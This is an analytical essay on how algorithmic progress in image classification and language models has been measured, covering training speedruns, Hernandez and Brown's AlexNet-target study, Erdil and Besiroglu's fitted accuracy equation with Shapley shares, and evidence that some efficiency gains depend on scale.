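Supporters of open speed contests still think they are the better test. varunneal, in a post on improvements to Muon, quotes Jordan as saying that he sees no relationship between good-looking papers on optimisers and optimisers that work: "I only trust speedruns." He has a point about baselines, because researchers proposing a new method in a paper have little reason to tune the old one well, while in a contest the old method is somebody's record and has usually been tuned thoroughly.

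Kasimbeg and colleagues object that a record-setting entry can change both the optimiser and the architecture, and that results from short runs may not hold for longer ones. Both sides' criticisms are valid. The contests give good evidence that a full training setup is fast on one task, while AlgoPerf gives better evidence of how much the optimiser contributes to that speed.

### What happens to accuracy

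A fast run could reach its target by luck, or by fitting the test pictures. Coleman and colleagues checked for both by rerunning fast.ai's ImageNet entries five times each and testing the networks on 2,864 new photographs from the website Flickr:

| Network | Runs that reached 93% | Top-5 accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| fast.ai, 1 machine | 4 of 5 | 91.9% |
| fast.ai, 4 machines | 3 of 5 | 91.3% |
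| fast.ai, 8 machines | 5 of 5 | 91.5% |
| fast.ai, 16 machines | 5 of 5 | 91.3% |
| Google, one TPU | 5 of 5 | 92.6% |
| PyTorch's ready-made ResNet-50 | | 92.2% |

Two of fast.ai's four entries missed the target at least once, and Coleman and colleagues suspect that progressive resizing makes the final accuracy less reliable. On the new photographs, the fast.ai networks scored 0.3 to 0.9 points below PyTorch's. There are so few photographs that each score has a standard error of about half a point, so the difference may be due to chance, although all four networks scored lower.

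Jordan's rule of averaging over many runs deals with the first problem. His 94% program averaged 94.01% over 1,000 runs, so a large share of them fell below 94%.

To check for the second, he ran his 96% program on three other datasets, changing no settings except to turn off flips for house numbers. It at least matched published ResNet-18 results on all three and beat them by 1.7 points on CIFAR-100. His program averages over several views of each test picture and the ResNet-18 results do not, so the comparison doesn't prove that his training is better. But it does suggest that years of competition on CIFAR-10 haven't produced a recipe that works only there.

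A record at one accuracy is a poor guide to the best recipe for a higher one. Each extra point gets more expensive:

| Target | Time on one A100 | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | 3.29 s | 3.6 × 10¹⁴ |
| 95% | 10.4 s | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ |
| 96% | 46.3 s | 7.2 × 10¹⁵ |

Going from 94% to 96% took 20 times the computation, and Jordan also had to enlarge the network and add Cutout, the method that blanks out a square of each picture. He tested Cutout on the 94% network too, with 400 runs for each figure:

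| Epochs | Without Cutout | With Cutout |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.02% | 92.81% |
| 20 | 94.65% | 94.17% |
| 40 | 94.82% | 94.90% |
| 80 | 94.87% | 95.24% |

Cutout roughly doubles the number of epochs a network needs to reach 94% accuracy, so it is a poor choice in a race to that mark. Without it, however, the same network hardly improves after 40 epochs and never reaches 95%.

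## Estimates from the historical record

Speed records cover only a few datasets, and each contest has its own rules, so researchers estimate the whole field's rate of progress from networks that others have published since 2012. Some fix a target accuracy and track the least computation needed to reach it. Others fit an equation that relates accuracy to computation, data and date. Epoch AI's newsletter *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the first approach "lines on a graph" and the second "fancy statistics". Both approaches measure algorithmic progress, which includes improvements in architecture as well as training technique.

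### A fixed target

Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1% as the target. They trained later networks from public code, mostly PyTorch's examples, and noted how many epochs each one took to match AlexNet. Multiplying the epochs by the operations per picture gives a number proportional to the total computation:

| Network | Year | Epochs to reach the target | Billion operations per picture | Product | Saving |
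|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 69.3 | 1 |
| VGG-11 | 2014 | 12 | 7.98 | 95.8 | 0.7 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 16.0 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-50 | 2015 | 8 | 3.86 | 30.9 | 2.2 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 6.3 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 3.4 | 21 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 2.8 | 25 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 1.6 | 44 |

The operation counts leave out the backward pass, which would hardly change the ratios.

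A more accurate network does not always need less computation to reach a low accuracy target. VGG-11 ends up much more accurate than AlexNet but needs more computation to match AlexNet's accuracy. ResNet-50 reduces the computation by only a factor of 2.2, because it is much larger than the target requires. When Hernandez and Brown reduced its depth, width and image size, it needed 2.1 times less computation. Their trend therefore includes only the network that needed the least computation at each date.

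EfficientNet-B0 needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, seven years later. The halving time follows from the number of halvings in a factor of 44:

halving time = 84 months / log₂(44) = 84 / 5.46 ≈ 15.4 months

Hernandez and Brown estimate that the computation needed to train a network to AlexNet's accuracy halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, a 44-fold reduction overall. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency*, a summary of the same work, takes Moore's law to mean that a dollar buys twice as much computation every two years, which comes to 2^3.5, or about 11 times as much, over those seven years. The two gains multiply, because better hardware makes each operation cheaper and better algorithms need fewer operations. On these figures, training a network to AlexNet's accuracy became about 500 times cheaper, and algorithms contributed the larger factor.

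Hernandez and Brown also tried a harder target, ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9%. They report that the training compute needed to reach it fell tenfold in four years, with a halving time of 17 months. These figures are slightly inconsistent, since a tenfold drop in 48 months means a halving every 14 or 15 months, but either halving time is close to the AlexNet result. The price of reaching nearly the same accuracy in the DAWNBench contest fell much faster after 2017, from $2,323 to $12.60, or 184-fold, but price also reflects changes in hardware and cloud costs.

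### What the factor of 44 contains

EfficientNet-B0 needed 22 times fewer epochs than AlexNet and about half as many operations per picture. GoogLeNet needed 11 times fewer epochs than AlexNet but 2.6 times as many operations per picture, while ShuffleNet v2 needed about five times fewer of both.

Hernandez and Brown attribute the drop in epochs mostly to changes in the network rather than to training technique. They list sparser connections, batch normalisation, residual connections, automated architecture search and better-chosen network sizes. An earlier paper had found that batch normalisation alone cut the computation needed to match a 2014 network by a factor of 14. Hernandez and Brown tested few of these causes separately, and they warn that such savings may not combine in a simple way.

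Training technique still had a large effect on the measurements. PyTorch's example code cut the learning rate by a factor of ten every 30 epochs, and many networks reached AlexNet's accuracy in exactly 31 epochs, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown therefore gave every network except AlexNet a smoother schedule. This often raised the measured saving by a factor of two to four, without meaningfully changing final accuracy. At a halving time of 15.4 months, that factor equals about 15 to 31 months of progress.

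The smoother schedule does not simply account for a fixed part of the factor of 44. EfficientNet's creators supplied its figure from their own training run, and AlexNet might not have gained much from the same change. Smoothing speeds up early learning, which helps the newer networks because they pass the target early in their runs. AlexNet has to finish its run to reach the target, which is its own final accuracy.

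That final stretch also inflates the saving. AlexNet reached 78.8% after 62 epochs and gained 0.3 points in the other 28. If its inventors had stopped at 62, the saving would have been a factor of 30, and the halving time about 17 months. But 44 may also be too low. Apart from using the smoother schedule, Hernandez and Brown did little to tune the later networks to reach AlexNet's accuracy quickly. The copy of AlexNet in the comparison probably had better starting weights than the original. Hernandez and Brown's strongest point is that the measurement starts with AlexNet and so excludes the gain from AlexNet itself. Scaling up the methods of 2011 to the same accuracy might have taken an enormous amount of computation.

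The count covers only the final training run. Automated architecture search, which produced EfficientNet, takes a great deal of computation before that run begins.

Hernandez and Brown used their result to estimate effective compute, the computation that older methods would have needed to match a newer result. The largest AI training runs used about 300,000 times more computation in 2018 than in 2012. Multiplying this by ShuffleNet v2's 25-fold saving gives a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They rightly call this estimate more speculative than their main result, because it applies a saving measured on small image networks to the largest systems of every kind.

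### An equation for accuracy

Erdil and Besiroglu wanted an estimate that did not depend on a single target. They used data on 124 networks tested on ImageNet, including each one's top-1 accuracy, year, training computation and number of training pictures, and fitted the equation

accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale:

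C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(computation / 4.7 × 10¹⁷)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(pictures / 1.28 million)

The divisors are AlexNet's computation in FLOP and number of training pictures, so both logarithms are zero for AlexNet. Its predicted accuracy is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7%. Erdil and Besiroglu list its accuracy as about 63%.

Because the equation multiplies the two terms, a shortage of either computation or data holds accuracy down. For accurate networks it behaves much like a sum of two errors:

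error ≈ (an error from limited computation) + (an error from limited data)

Doubling computation lowers the first error by about 10%, and a year of algorithmic progress lowers it by about 15%. Doubling the number of images lowers the second error by about 4%, and a year of progress lowers it by about 2%.

Progress that raises C is compute-augmenting, because it acts like having more computation. Progress that raises D is data-augmenting. The doubling time of effective compute is the time in which the yearly term adds as much to C as a doubling of computation would:

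doubling time = ln 2 × 0.154 / 0.159 = 0.67 years ≈ 8.1 months

Erdil and Besiroglu's main estimate, a doubling time of nine months, comes from a bootstrap. They drew 100 random samples from their networks, with repeats allowed, and refitted the equation to each. The average doubling time was 8.95 months, with a 95% interval of 3.55 to 25.4 months. A nine-month doubling time means growth by a factor of 2.5 per year, and the ends of the interval mean factors of about 10 and 1.4.

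This interval is too wide to clearly separate the nine-month estimate from Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. It is wide partly because quite different sets of coefficients fit the data almost equally well. In 2% to 5% of the samples, the best fit jumped to one of those other sets.

### Dividing a joint gain

A doubling time alone does not show how much of an actual improvement came from algorithms. That share also depends on how much computation and data grew over the same period. The calculated share changes with the order in which the causes are added, so the Shapley value averages each cause's contribution over every possible order.

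Karpathy's digit reader is a good small example, because he measured the error rate for all four combinations:

| | 7,291 training digits | 50,000 training digits |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 4.09% | 2.74% |
| Modern methods | 1.59% | 1.25% |

The total gain is 4.09 − 1.25 = 2.84 points. If technique comes first, it removes 4.09 − 1.59 = 2.50 points, and the extra data then remove 0.34. If the data come first, they remove 4.09 − 2.74 = 1.35 points, and technique then removes 1.49.

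technique: (2.50 + 1.49) / 2 = 2.00 points, or 70%

data: (1.35 + 0.34) / 2 = 0.85 points, or 30%

The shares always add up to the whole gain, which is one reason economists like the method. Technique's share changes only slightly, to 73%, if the gain is measured as a proportional fall in errors rather than in percentage points.

However, the calculation cannot separate causes that changed together, and Karpathy's runs also differed in length, so each share includes some extra computation. The share for data includes the most. A three-way division would need more runs with the length held fixed, and an average over six orderings of the causes instead of two.

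### The shares for published networks

The same calculation works on predictions from Erdil and Besiroglu's equation. For AlexNet and ResNet-50, the training pictures are the same, so only the date and the computation change. If ResNet-50 dates from 2015 and used 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the predicted accuracies are:

| | AlexNet's computation | ResNet-50's computation |
|---|---|---|
| Methods of 2012 | 60.7% | 65.2% |
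| Methods of 2015 | 68.8% | 72.3% |

Better algorithms add 8.1 points if they come before the extra computation and 7.1 if they come after it. The extra computation adds 4.5 points if it comes first and 3.5 if it comes second. Averaging over the two orders attributes 65% of the gain to algorithms and 35% to computation, in line with the published shares of 64.9% and 35.1%.

Every number in this table is a prediction, whereas Karpathy's four error rates were all measured. Nobody trained a 2012 network with ResNet-50's computation, or a 2015 network with AlexNet's, to fill in the other two corners. The prediction for ResNet-50 is three points below the accuracy published in 2015. The shares divide up the rise in the fitted curve, which differs slightly from the rise in real accuracy.

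Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the calculation for several pairs. BiT-L and ViT-e are much larger than the others and trained on extra photographs as well as ImageNet's:

| From | To | Algorithms | Computation | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ResNet-50 | 64.9% | 35.1% | none |
| AlexNet | ResNeXt-101 | 70.6% | 29.3% | none |
| AlexNet | BiT-L | 40.8% | 47.2% | 12.1% |
| AlexNet | ViT-e | 41.6% | 43.6% | 14.8% |
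| ResNet-50 | BiT-L | 30.7% | 47.3% | 22.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ViT-e | 34.1% | 40.9% | 25.0% |
| ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | 24.9% | 49.8% | 25.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 | ViT-e | 30.3% | 41.6% | 28.1% |

Algorithms account for about two thirds of the early gains and about 30% of the later ones. The equation assumes that algorithms improve at a constant yearly rate, so their share falls because later teams increased computation and data so much. The drop is therefore not evidence that algorithmic progress slowed. Erdil and Besiroglu say their data are not good enough to show whether the pace of innovation changed.

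*Revisiting algorithmic progress*, Erdil and Besiroglu's (2022) short summary of the paper, gives rounder shares of about 45% for computation, 45% for algorithms and 10% for data. These are close to the shares for comparisons that start with AlexNet, but they overstate algorithms' share for the period after ResNet-50. People often repeat them as if they described the field in general.

### How much the choice of target matters

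Erdil and Besiroglu object that Hernandez and Brown's method depends on the chosen target, and use their own equation to show by how much:

| Target top-1 accuracy | Halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

The halving time at the hardest target is less than a tenth of the one at the easiest because the formula for accuracy multiplies σ(C) by σ(D). Since σ(C) can never exceed 1, accuracy can never exceed σ(D), no matter how much computation a team uses. With the methods of 2012 and ImageNet's own pictures, this ceiling is 85.6%. The computation needed to reach a target grows without limit as the target approaches the ceiling, so a slight rise in the ceiling greatly reduces the computation needed for targets near it.

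Between 60% and 80% accuracy, though, the halving time hardly changes. This weakens one of Erdil and Besiroglu's explanations for why their halving time is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's. They suggest that measuring progress at AlexNet's accuracy misses some of it, because that accuracy is easy to reach. But their own equation gives a halving time of 7.7 months at 60%, close to AlexNet's accuracy, which is still only about half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months.

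Their other explanation is that newer software libraries run the same operations faster, both for new networks and for old ones that are retrained. This does not explain much either, because faster code leaves the FLOP count unchanged. It could matter only for networks whose computation Erdil and Besiroglu estimated from processor hours. They multiplied those hours by the chip's peak speed and an assumed rate of use, often 30%. A better library shortens the run, so this method underestimates the FLOP and makes the network look more efficient than it was.

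More likely, the two studies differ because they treat training recipes differently. Hernandez and Brown trained most of their networks with nearly the same settings, including the same optimiser, batch size and weight decay. Erdil and Besiroglu took each network with the recipe its inventors had used, so their rate includes improvements in recipes that Hernandez and Brown's mostly excludes. But with an interval of 4 to 25 months, the difference between 16 and nine months could easily be chance, so it is not a reliable measure of technique's contribution.

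### Whatever improves with the year

In the fitted equation, "algorithms" means the part of the improvement associated with the calendar year after accounting for computation and data. This includes residual connections and mixup. It would also include several changes that have little to do with better algorithms, such as more tuning on the validation images or more views of each test image, if these became more common over the years.

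The equation also treats all networks from the same year as equally advanced, which is clearly false because some teams know more than others. Epoch AI's newsletter describes the same assumption in an earlier paper by the newsletter's author, and an argument that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than that paper's estimate. Nobody has worked out the equivalent correction for the vision data.

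Separating the effect of architecture from that of training technique would require networks that differ in only one of the two, and Erdil and Besiroglu's rules for their dataset exclude most of these. They included at most three networks from each paper and left out re-implementations of older networks, such as a ResNet-50 retrained in 2021 with a modern recipe, because they considered the reported accuracy unreliable. As a result, modern recipes appear in the data almost only with new architectures. Erdil and Besiroglu also left out networks found by automated search, because these may scale differently. That rule would exclude EfficientNet, which is the end point of Hernandez and Brown's trend.

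The equation can still give a rough comparison between a retrained network and the trend. Wightman and colleagues' longest recipe, A1, took about 1.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For that much computation and ImageNet's images, the equation predicts 75.4% accuracy with the methods of 2015 and 83.0% with those of 2021. ResNet-50, the 2015 network, scored 80.4% with the 2021 recipe. The fit is too coarse to determine how much of the progress between those years came from technique. Technique's share would be about two thirds by these figures, but the equation already underestimated ResNet-50 with its old recipe by three or four points, and correcting for that would bring the share down to roughly a fifth. The equation's typical error is about two points at 75% accuracy, which is half of what A1 gained over PyTorch's old recipe.

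A further objection applies to any division of credit between computation and algorithms. In a forum discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, one participant argued that most of the danger in relying on compute limits comes from algorithms, because algorithmic progress would barely slow if very large training runs were paused. Another replied that such comparisons over time are not causal, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use computation that isn't counted in the final run. If computation stopped growing, algorithmic progress would stall too.

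The first participant answered that most of these experiments are small, so a limit on the largest runs would not stop them. Both points seem right, but they concern different policies. Experiments on image classifiers did cost money, and fast.ai spent far more on developing its 18-minute ImageNet record than on the record run itself. A Shapley share divides the credit for an improvement that happened, so it cannot be used to predict what would have happened if researchers had had smaller computers.

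### The puzzle of data-augmenting progress

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that algorithmic progress mostly augments computation. They attribute 59.7% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 to compute-augmenting progress and only 5.2% to data-augmenting progress. The retraining experiments, however, found large gains on a fixed set of images, and many of the methods involved, such as crops, mixup and dropout, are meant to get more out of limited data.

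Part of the conflict is only apparent, because a method that raises accuracy on fixed data need not be data-augmenting. A method that works like doubling the computation also raises accuracy on the same pictures, since it increases C and leaves D unchanged. To find out which kind of progress a new method makes, one has to give the old method more computation, or more data, and see which lets it catch up.

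On Karpathy's digits, the old method didn't catch up with the new one when given either longer training or nearly seven times as many digits. Better technique therefore helped at least as much as that increase in data, which makes it strongly data-augmenting on this task. However, Karpathy didn't test whether a larger network of the old kind would have done just as well.

The ImageNet results are more mixed. Training for longer did not help ResNet-50 with the old recipe, but a team can also spend computation on a larger network. The 152-layer ResNet reached 78.3% accuracy with an older recipe, about the same as ResNet-50 with the short A3 recipe. In Erdil and Besiroglu's equation, computation includes both network size and the number of epochs. A recipe that lets a small network match a large one therefore counts as compute-augmenting, even if it works by preventing the small network from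 memorising the training images.

The rest of the conflict comes from imprecise measurement. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that effective compute grows by 101% a year and effective data by 38%. These are differences in natural logarithms, so they correspond to yearly factors of about 2.7 and 1.5. The interval for effective data runs from −47% to 134%, or a factor of 0.6 to 3.8. At the top of that range, data-augmenting progress would be faster than their central estimate for compute-augmenting progress. At the bottom, researchers would get worse at using data every year, which is hard to believe.

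The data side is so uncertain because networks trained only on ImageNet all use the same number of pictures, so they cannot show the effect of changing that number. That effect has to be estimated from networks trained on extra photographs, and most of those networks are also recent and very large. Erdil and Besiroglu found that the coefficients for data took unrealistic values in about 5% of samples unless they added a mild preference for coefficients near zero. This preference is a sensible precaution, but it has the most influence on the coefficients that the evidence constrains least.

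The form of the equation may also attribute some progress to the wrong source. It implies that the methods of 2012 could have reached 80% accuracy on ImageNet's own pictures with about 100,000 times AlexNet's computation. Nobody has tried this, but it seems doubtful. ResNet-200 is a much better design than anything from 2012, yet its accuracy fell when Bello and colleagues trained it for longer without enough regularisation. If the old methods would have hit a limit well below 80%, then the methods that raised the limit were making better use of the data, and the equation has wrongly credited their gains to computation.

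The experiments and the historical fit are consistent. The fit gives fairly good evidence that compute-augmenting progress was fast, but almost no evidence that data-augmenting progress was slow. The retraining results suggest that data-augmenting progress was considerable for small training sets.

The size of the training set also matters for the Shapley shares, which average over gains that most teams made while computation was growing quickly. But for a hospital with 5,000 scans and no way to get more, a method that works like having seven times the data could help more than any likely increase in computation.

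### Estimates since 2022

No one seems to have replaced the nine-month figure for image classification, and newer work mostly reuses it. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses the 2022 paper's rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which is again a factor of 2.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) includes the same figure among four estimates of how fast AI becomes more efficient. The other three come from language models, and the four span an order of magnitude.

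The estimates in these papers rest on the same 124 networks and the same equation, so they do not independently confirm one another. The data stop in 2022, so the result does not reflect newer optimisers such as Muon.

Recent research has shifted to a related quantity, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research input doubles. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated it for computer vision, among other fields. Tadepalli lists their vision estimate as 1.26 (range 0.73 to 2.09) and another vision-based estimate as 1.2 (range 0.4 to 3.6).

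The value 1 matters in debates about whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own development. Above 1, each doubling of research effort more than doubles efficiency, which can supply the effort for the next round. Below 1, progress slows unless people keep adding researchers or computers. Both ranges include values above and below 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that their measures of research input and output are very imperfect, and they call for experiments instead of more fits to old data.

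The effects of time and growing computation are particularly hard to separate in a fit to historical data, because both increased together. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) argues that growing computation may explain most of the measured algorithmic progress in language models, because some methods save more computation at larger scales. If the same holds for image classifiers, the nine-month doubling time describes a period in which training runs kept growing, and progress with a fixed amount of computation would be slower.

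## Whether the gains depend on scale

A saving in computation measured on a small network may grow, shrink or vanish on a large one. If a method saves the same share in every training run, progress can continue on existing machines. If large savings appear only in the largest runs, progress would slow once those runs stopped growing.

### The gain as a function of computation

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which a new method cuts the computation needed for the same performance. Researchers usually report it as one number. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat it as a function f(C), where C is the old method's computation:

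new method's computation = C / f(C)

Suppose that the loss of two methods falls as a power of the computation. Counting both computation and loss in multiples of one small run, with made-up exponents,

old loss = C^(−0.1)

new loss = C^(−0.125)

| Loss to reach | Old method's computation | New method's computation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.316 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 10 billion | 100 million | 100 |

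Setting the two losses equal gives f(C) = C^(1 − 0.1/0.125) = C^0.2. A team that tested the new method only on the small run would find no gain and probably drop it. If the exponents were equal, the gain would be the same at every scale.

*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives another invented example. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text, might give a gain of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

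### Ablations on small language models

Gundlach and colleagues looked for such effects in language models, which learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. They started with a modern Transformer with 3.6 million weights, changed one component at a time, and measured the computation needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| A newer activation function, SwiGLU instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
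| A newer way to encode the position of each word | 1.44 |
| Normalising values before each layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| A simpler normalisation formula | 1.09 |
| AdamW instead of SGD | 1.67 |
| Best of three learning-rate schedules instead of the worst | under 1.05 |

Only the last two rows are training technique in the narrow sense.

The separate gains did not multiply when the changes were combined. Replacing an LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, with the modern Transformer gave a gain of 7.9, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7. In a second test, Gundlach and colleagues undid four of the newer changes in the Transformer at once. Based on the separate results, the expected gain was 3.55, but the measured gain was 1.33.

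They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The old engine would probably run worse there than it did in the Model T, so the swap exaggerates how much the new engine contributes.

Arithmetic alone can produce part of the same effect. Suppose a finished recipe takes 10 hours and each of two components saves 5. Removing either one raises the time to 15 hours, an apparent speedup of 1.5 times, and multiplying the two speedups gives 2.25. But removing both raises the time to 20 hours, so their combined speedup is only 2 times. Jordan found that savings on CIFAR-10 were roughly additive in this way.

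For the four Transformer changes, adding the savings instead of multiplying the gains predicts a combined gain of about 2.7. Individual training runs also give 2.7, but curves fitted across many network sizes give only 1.33. Additive savings may therefore explain the whole shortfall or less than half of it, depending on which measurement one uses.

### LSTM against Transformer

To see whether the gains change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers of 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each kind. They then fitted

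loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−a)

The 1.9 is an estimate of the unpredictability of the text itself, which no network can remove. A larger exponent a means extra computation helps more.

| Network | Exponent a |
|---|---|
| Modern Transformer | 0.093 |
| Transformer with the four changes undone | 0.089 |
| LSTM | 0.067 |

The two Transformers have nearly the same exponent, so the newer components give about the same gain at every scale tested. Switching from SGD to AdamW also hardly changed the exponent. The LSTM's exponent is clearly different. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a loss of 4.4.

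The exponents account for this growth. Subtracting the 1.9 leaves losses of 3.4 and 2.5, and the gain should rise by a factor of

(3.4 / 2.5)^(1/0.067 − 1/0.093) ≈ 3.6

which is close to 29 / 7.9, or 3.7. Extended to the computation of typical 2017 models, the fit gives a gain of about 77.

The second scale-dependent change is to the rule for dividing computation between a larger network and more text. A 2020 rule, named after Jared Kaplan, put most of any increase into the network. With ten times the computation, a team would make the network 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. The 2022 "Chinchilla" rule increases both about equally. By the paper's formula, the gain from switching is about 1.1 at 10¹⁸ FLOP, 1.2 at 10²⁰ and 18 at 10²⁴. A team working at 10¹⁸ FLOP would have had little reason to notice that the older rule was wrong.

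Gundlach and colleagues then extended everything to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023:

| Source | Gain | Share of the total, on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla | 3.7 | 16% |
| Changes whose gain does not depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the total, and most of that comes from architecture. The optimiser and the schedule, the main training choices tested, contribute very little to the growth with scale.

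Training technique may still matter for image classifiers. The language models in these experiments had so much text that they hardly overfitted, so methods to prevent memorising didn't help. Dropout made the LSTM worse, raising its best loss from 5.9 to 6.5. An ImageNet classifier is trained on each photograph dozens or hundreds of times, and much of its training recipe is meant to prevent the overfitting this can cause.

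### How far the extrapolation reaches

Training the largest Transformer in the scaling tests took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token. The 2023 figure is about 65,000 times larger, so a small error in an exponent becomes a large one when extrapolated that far.

Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25% in each direction. If the curves still pass through the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranges from 485 to 35,860. If the coefficient A stays fixed instead, it ranges from 17 to 2.16 million, but this range is too wide because fixing A also changes the losses at the sizes they measured. Even in the first test, the total gain could be about seven times lower or eleven times higher than the estimate of 3,360. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case,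 so that conclusion is more reliable than the total.

Tuning is a greater concern than the statistical error in the exponents, which is at most 0.001. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on scaling LSTMs, so a better training recipe might give the LSTM a larger exponent. The ResNet-50 comparisons had the same unfair-baseline problem, but here a modest improvement to the baseline could change the extrapolated gain by a large factor.

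The experiments also leave out better data, new ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture of experts, for which Gundlach and colleagues take a gain of 2 from other studies. Including rough estimates for all three at small scale raises the combined gain from 7.9 to about 76.

### The choice of reference

If gains depend on scale, the rate of algorithmic progress also depends on which old method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a lab that trains a larger Transformer with mixture of experts every year, using the same method each time. Its efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year because the gap widens with scale, while its gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of 2, a growth rate of zero.

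In this example, nobody invents anything after the first year. A trend measured against an old method can therefore show rapid progress even when the methods in use are not changing.

The same problem could arise for image classifiers, but it does not affect every estimate equally. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold saving by measuring how much less computation newer networks need to match AlexNet's accuracy. Because AlexNet's computation is fixed, growing budgets cannot raise f(C) by moving to a larger C, and people with small machines could use the gain too. This is good evidence that algorithmic progress in vision was not limited to gains at large scale.

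The nine-month estimate from Erdil and Besiroglu is more sensitive to whether the gains depend on scale. Their equation multiplies every network's effective compute by the same factor each year, regardless of size. If newer methods help large networks more, the estimate averages over that difference and so depends on which network sizes are in the data.

### The historical estimate for language models

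Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, adapted the same approach to text. They collected about 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with published scores on standard text collections, and fitted

loss = A / (effective weights)^α + B / (effective tokens)^β

Effective weights and effective tokens are the actual numbers of weights and tokens, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the date. Training computation is roughly proportional to weights times tokens, so the growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the two factors' growth rates. The estimated doubling time of effective compute is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months.

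At that rate, efficiency grows about 20,000-fold in ten years. Gundlach and colleagues quote a total of 22,000 for 2012 to 2023, which is 6.5 times their own figure of 3,360. Missing innovations could explain the gap, as could a slightly wrong exponent, given the ranges above. The two totals do not really conflict, but they lead to different expectations for small training runs, because Gundlach and colleagues put the gain at only about 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP. They compare this with the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years. On those figures, somebody with a small fixed budget gained less from algorithms than from cheaper chips.

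It is hard to tell from the historical data which explanation is right, because computation increased over time. Ho and colleagues tried versions of their equation in which scaling exponents could differ or change over time. These predicted held-out results about as well as the main version.

Whitfill raised a separate objection in a 2025 note on selection bias. Teams choose how much computation to use, and teams with better methods may choose differently from the rest. An equation that doesn't include the quality of each team's methods may then attribute the effect of those methods to the wrong cause. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Whitfill argues that correcting for this could reduce estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

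Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence than it seems. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. One is the estimate by Ho and colleagues, and another is explicitly a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. All three describe a period when training runs were growing fast, so they could share the same bias.

### The same test on images

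Image classifiers need separate tests of scale for computation and for the number of photographs, because computation can grow while the number of photographs stays the same. Jordan's results for Cutout, which blanks out part of each CIFAR-10 picture, show the effect of training longer on the same pictures. The table gives estimates of how long a run with Cutout takes to match the accuracy of a run without it. These estimates assume that accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the run's length between the lengths he tested.

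| Epochs without Cutout | Accuracy | Epochs with Cutout for the same accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.02% | about 19 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 94.65% | about 32 | 0.6 |
| 40 | 94.82% | about 37 | 1.1 |
| 80 | 94.87% | about 39 | 2.1 |

Cutout doubles the computation needed to reach a given accuracy in a short training run but halves it in a long one. Above 94.87% accuracy, the saving has no clear upper limit because the network without Cutout had almost stopped improving. Similarly, stochastic depth lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet at 100 epochs but raised it at 600.

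The gains from training technique can depend quite strongly on scale in vision, even though the gains from schedules and optimisers hardly did in the language experiments. Cutout becomes useful because the network runs out of new things to learn from 50,000 pictures, and with a larger collection that would happen later.

Gains from methods that limit memorising should shrink as the training set grows. Cubuk and colleagues found that augmentation on CIFAR-10 helped less with larger subsets. The dropout result for LSTMs suggests that such methods can hurt performance when there is enough fresh data. Neither result shows that all augmentation becomes useless, and the best strength of augmentation may also change with the amount of data.

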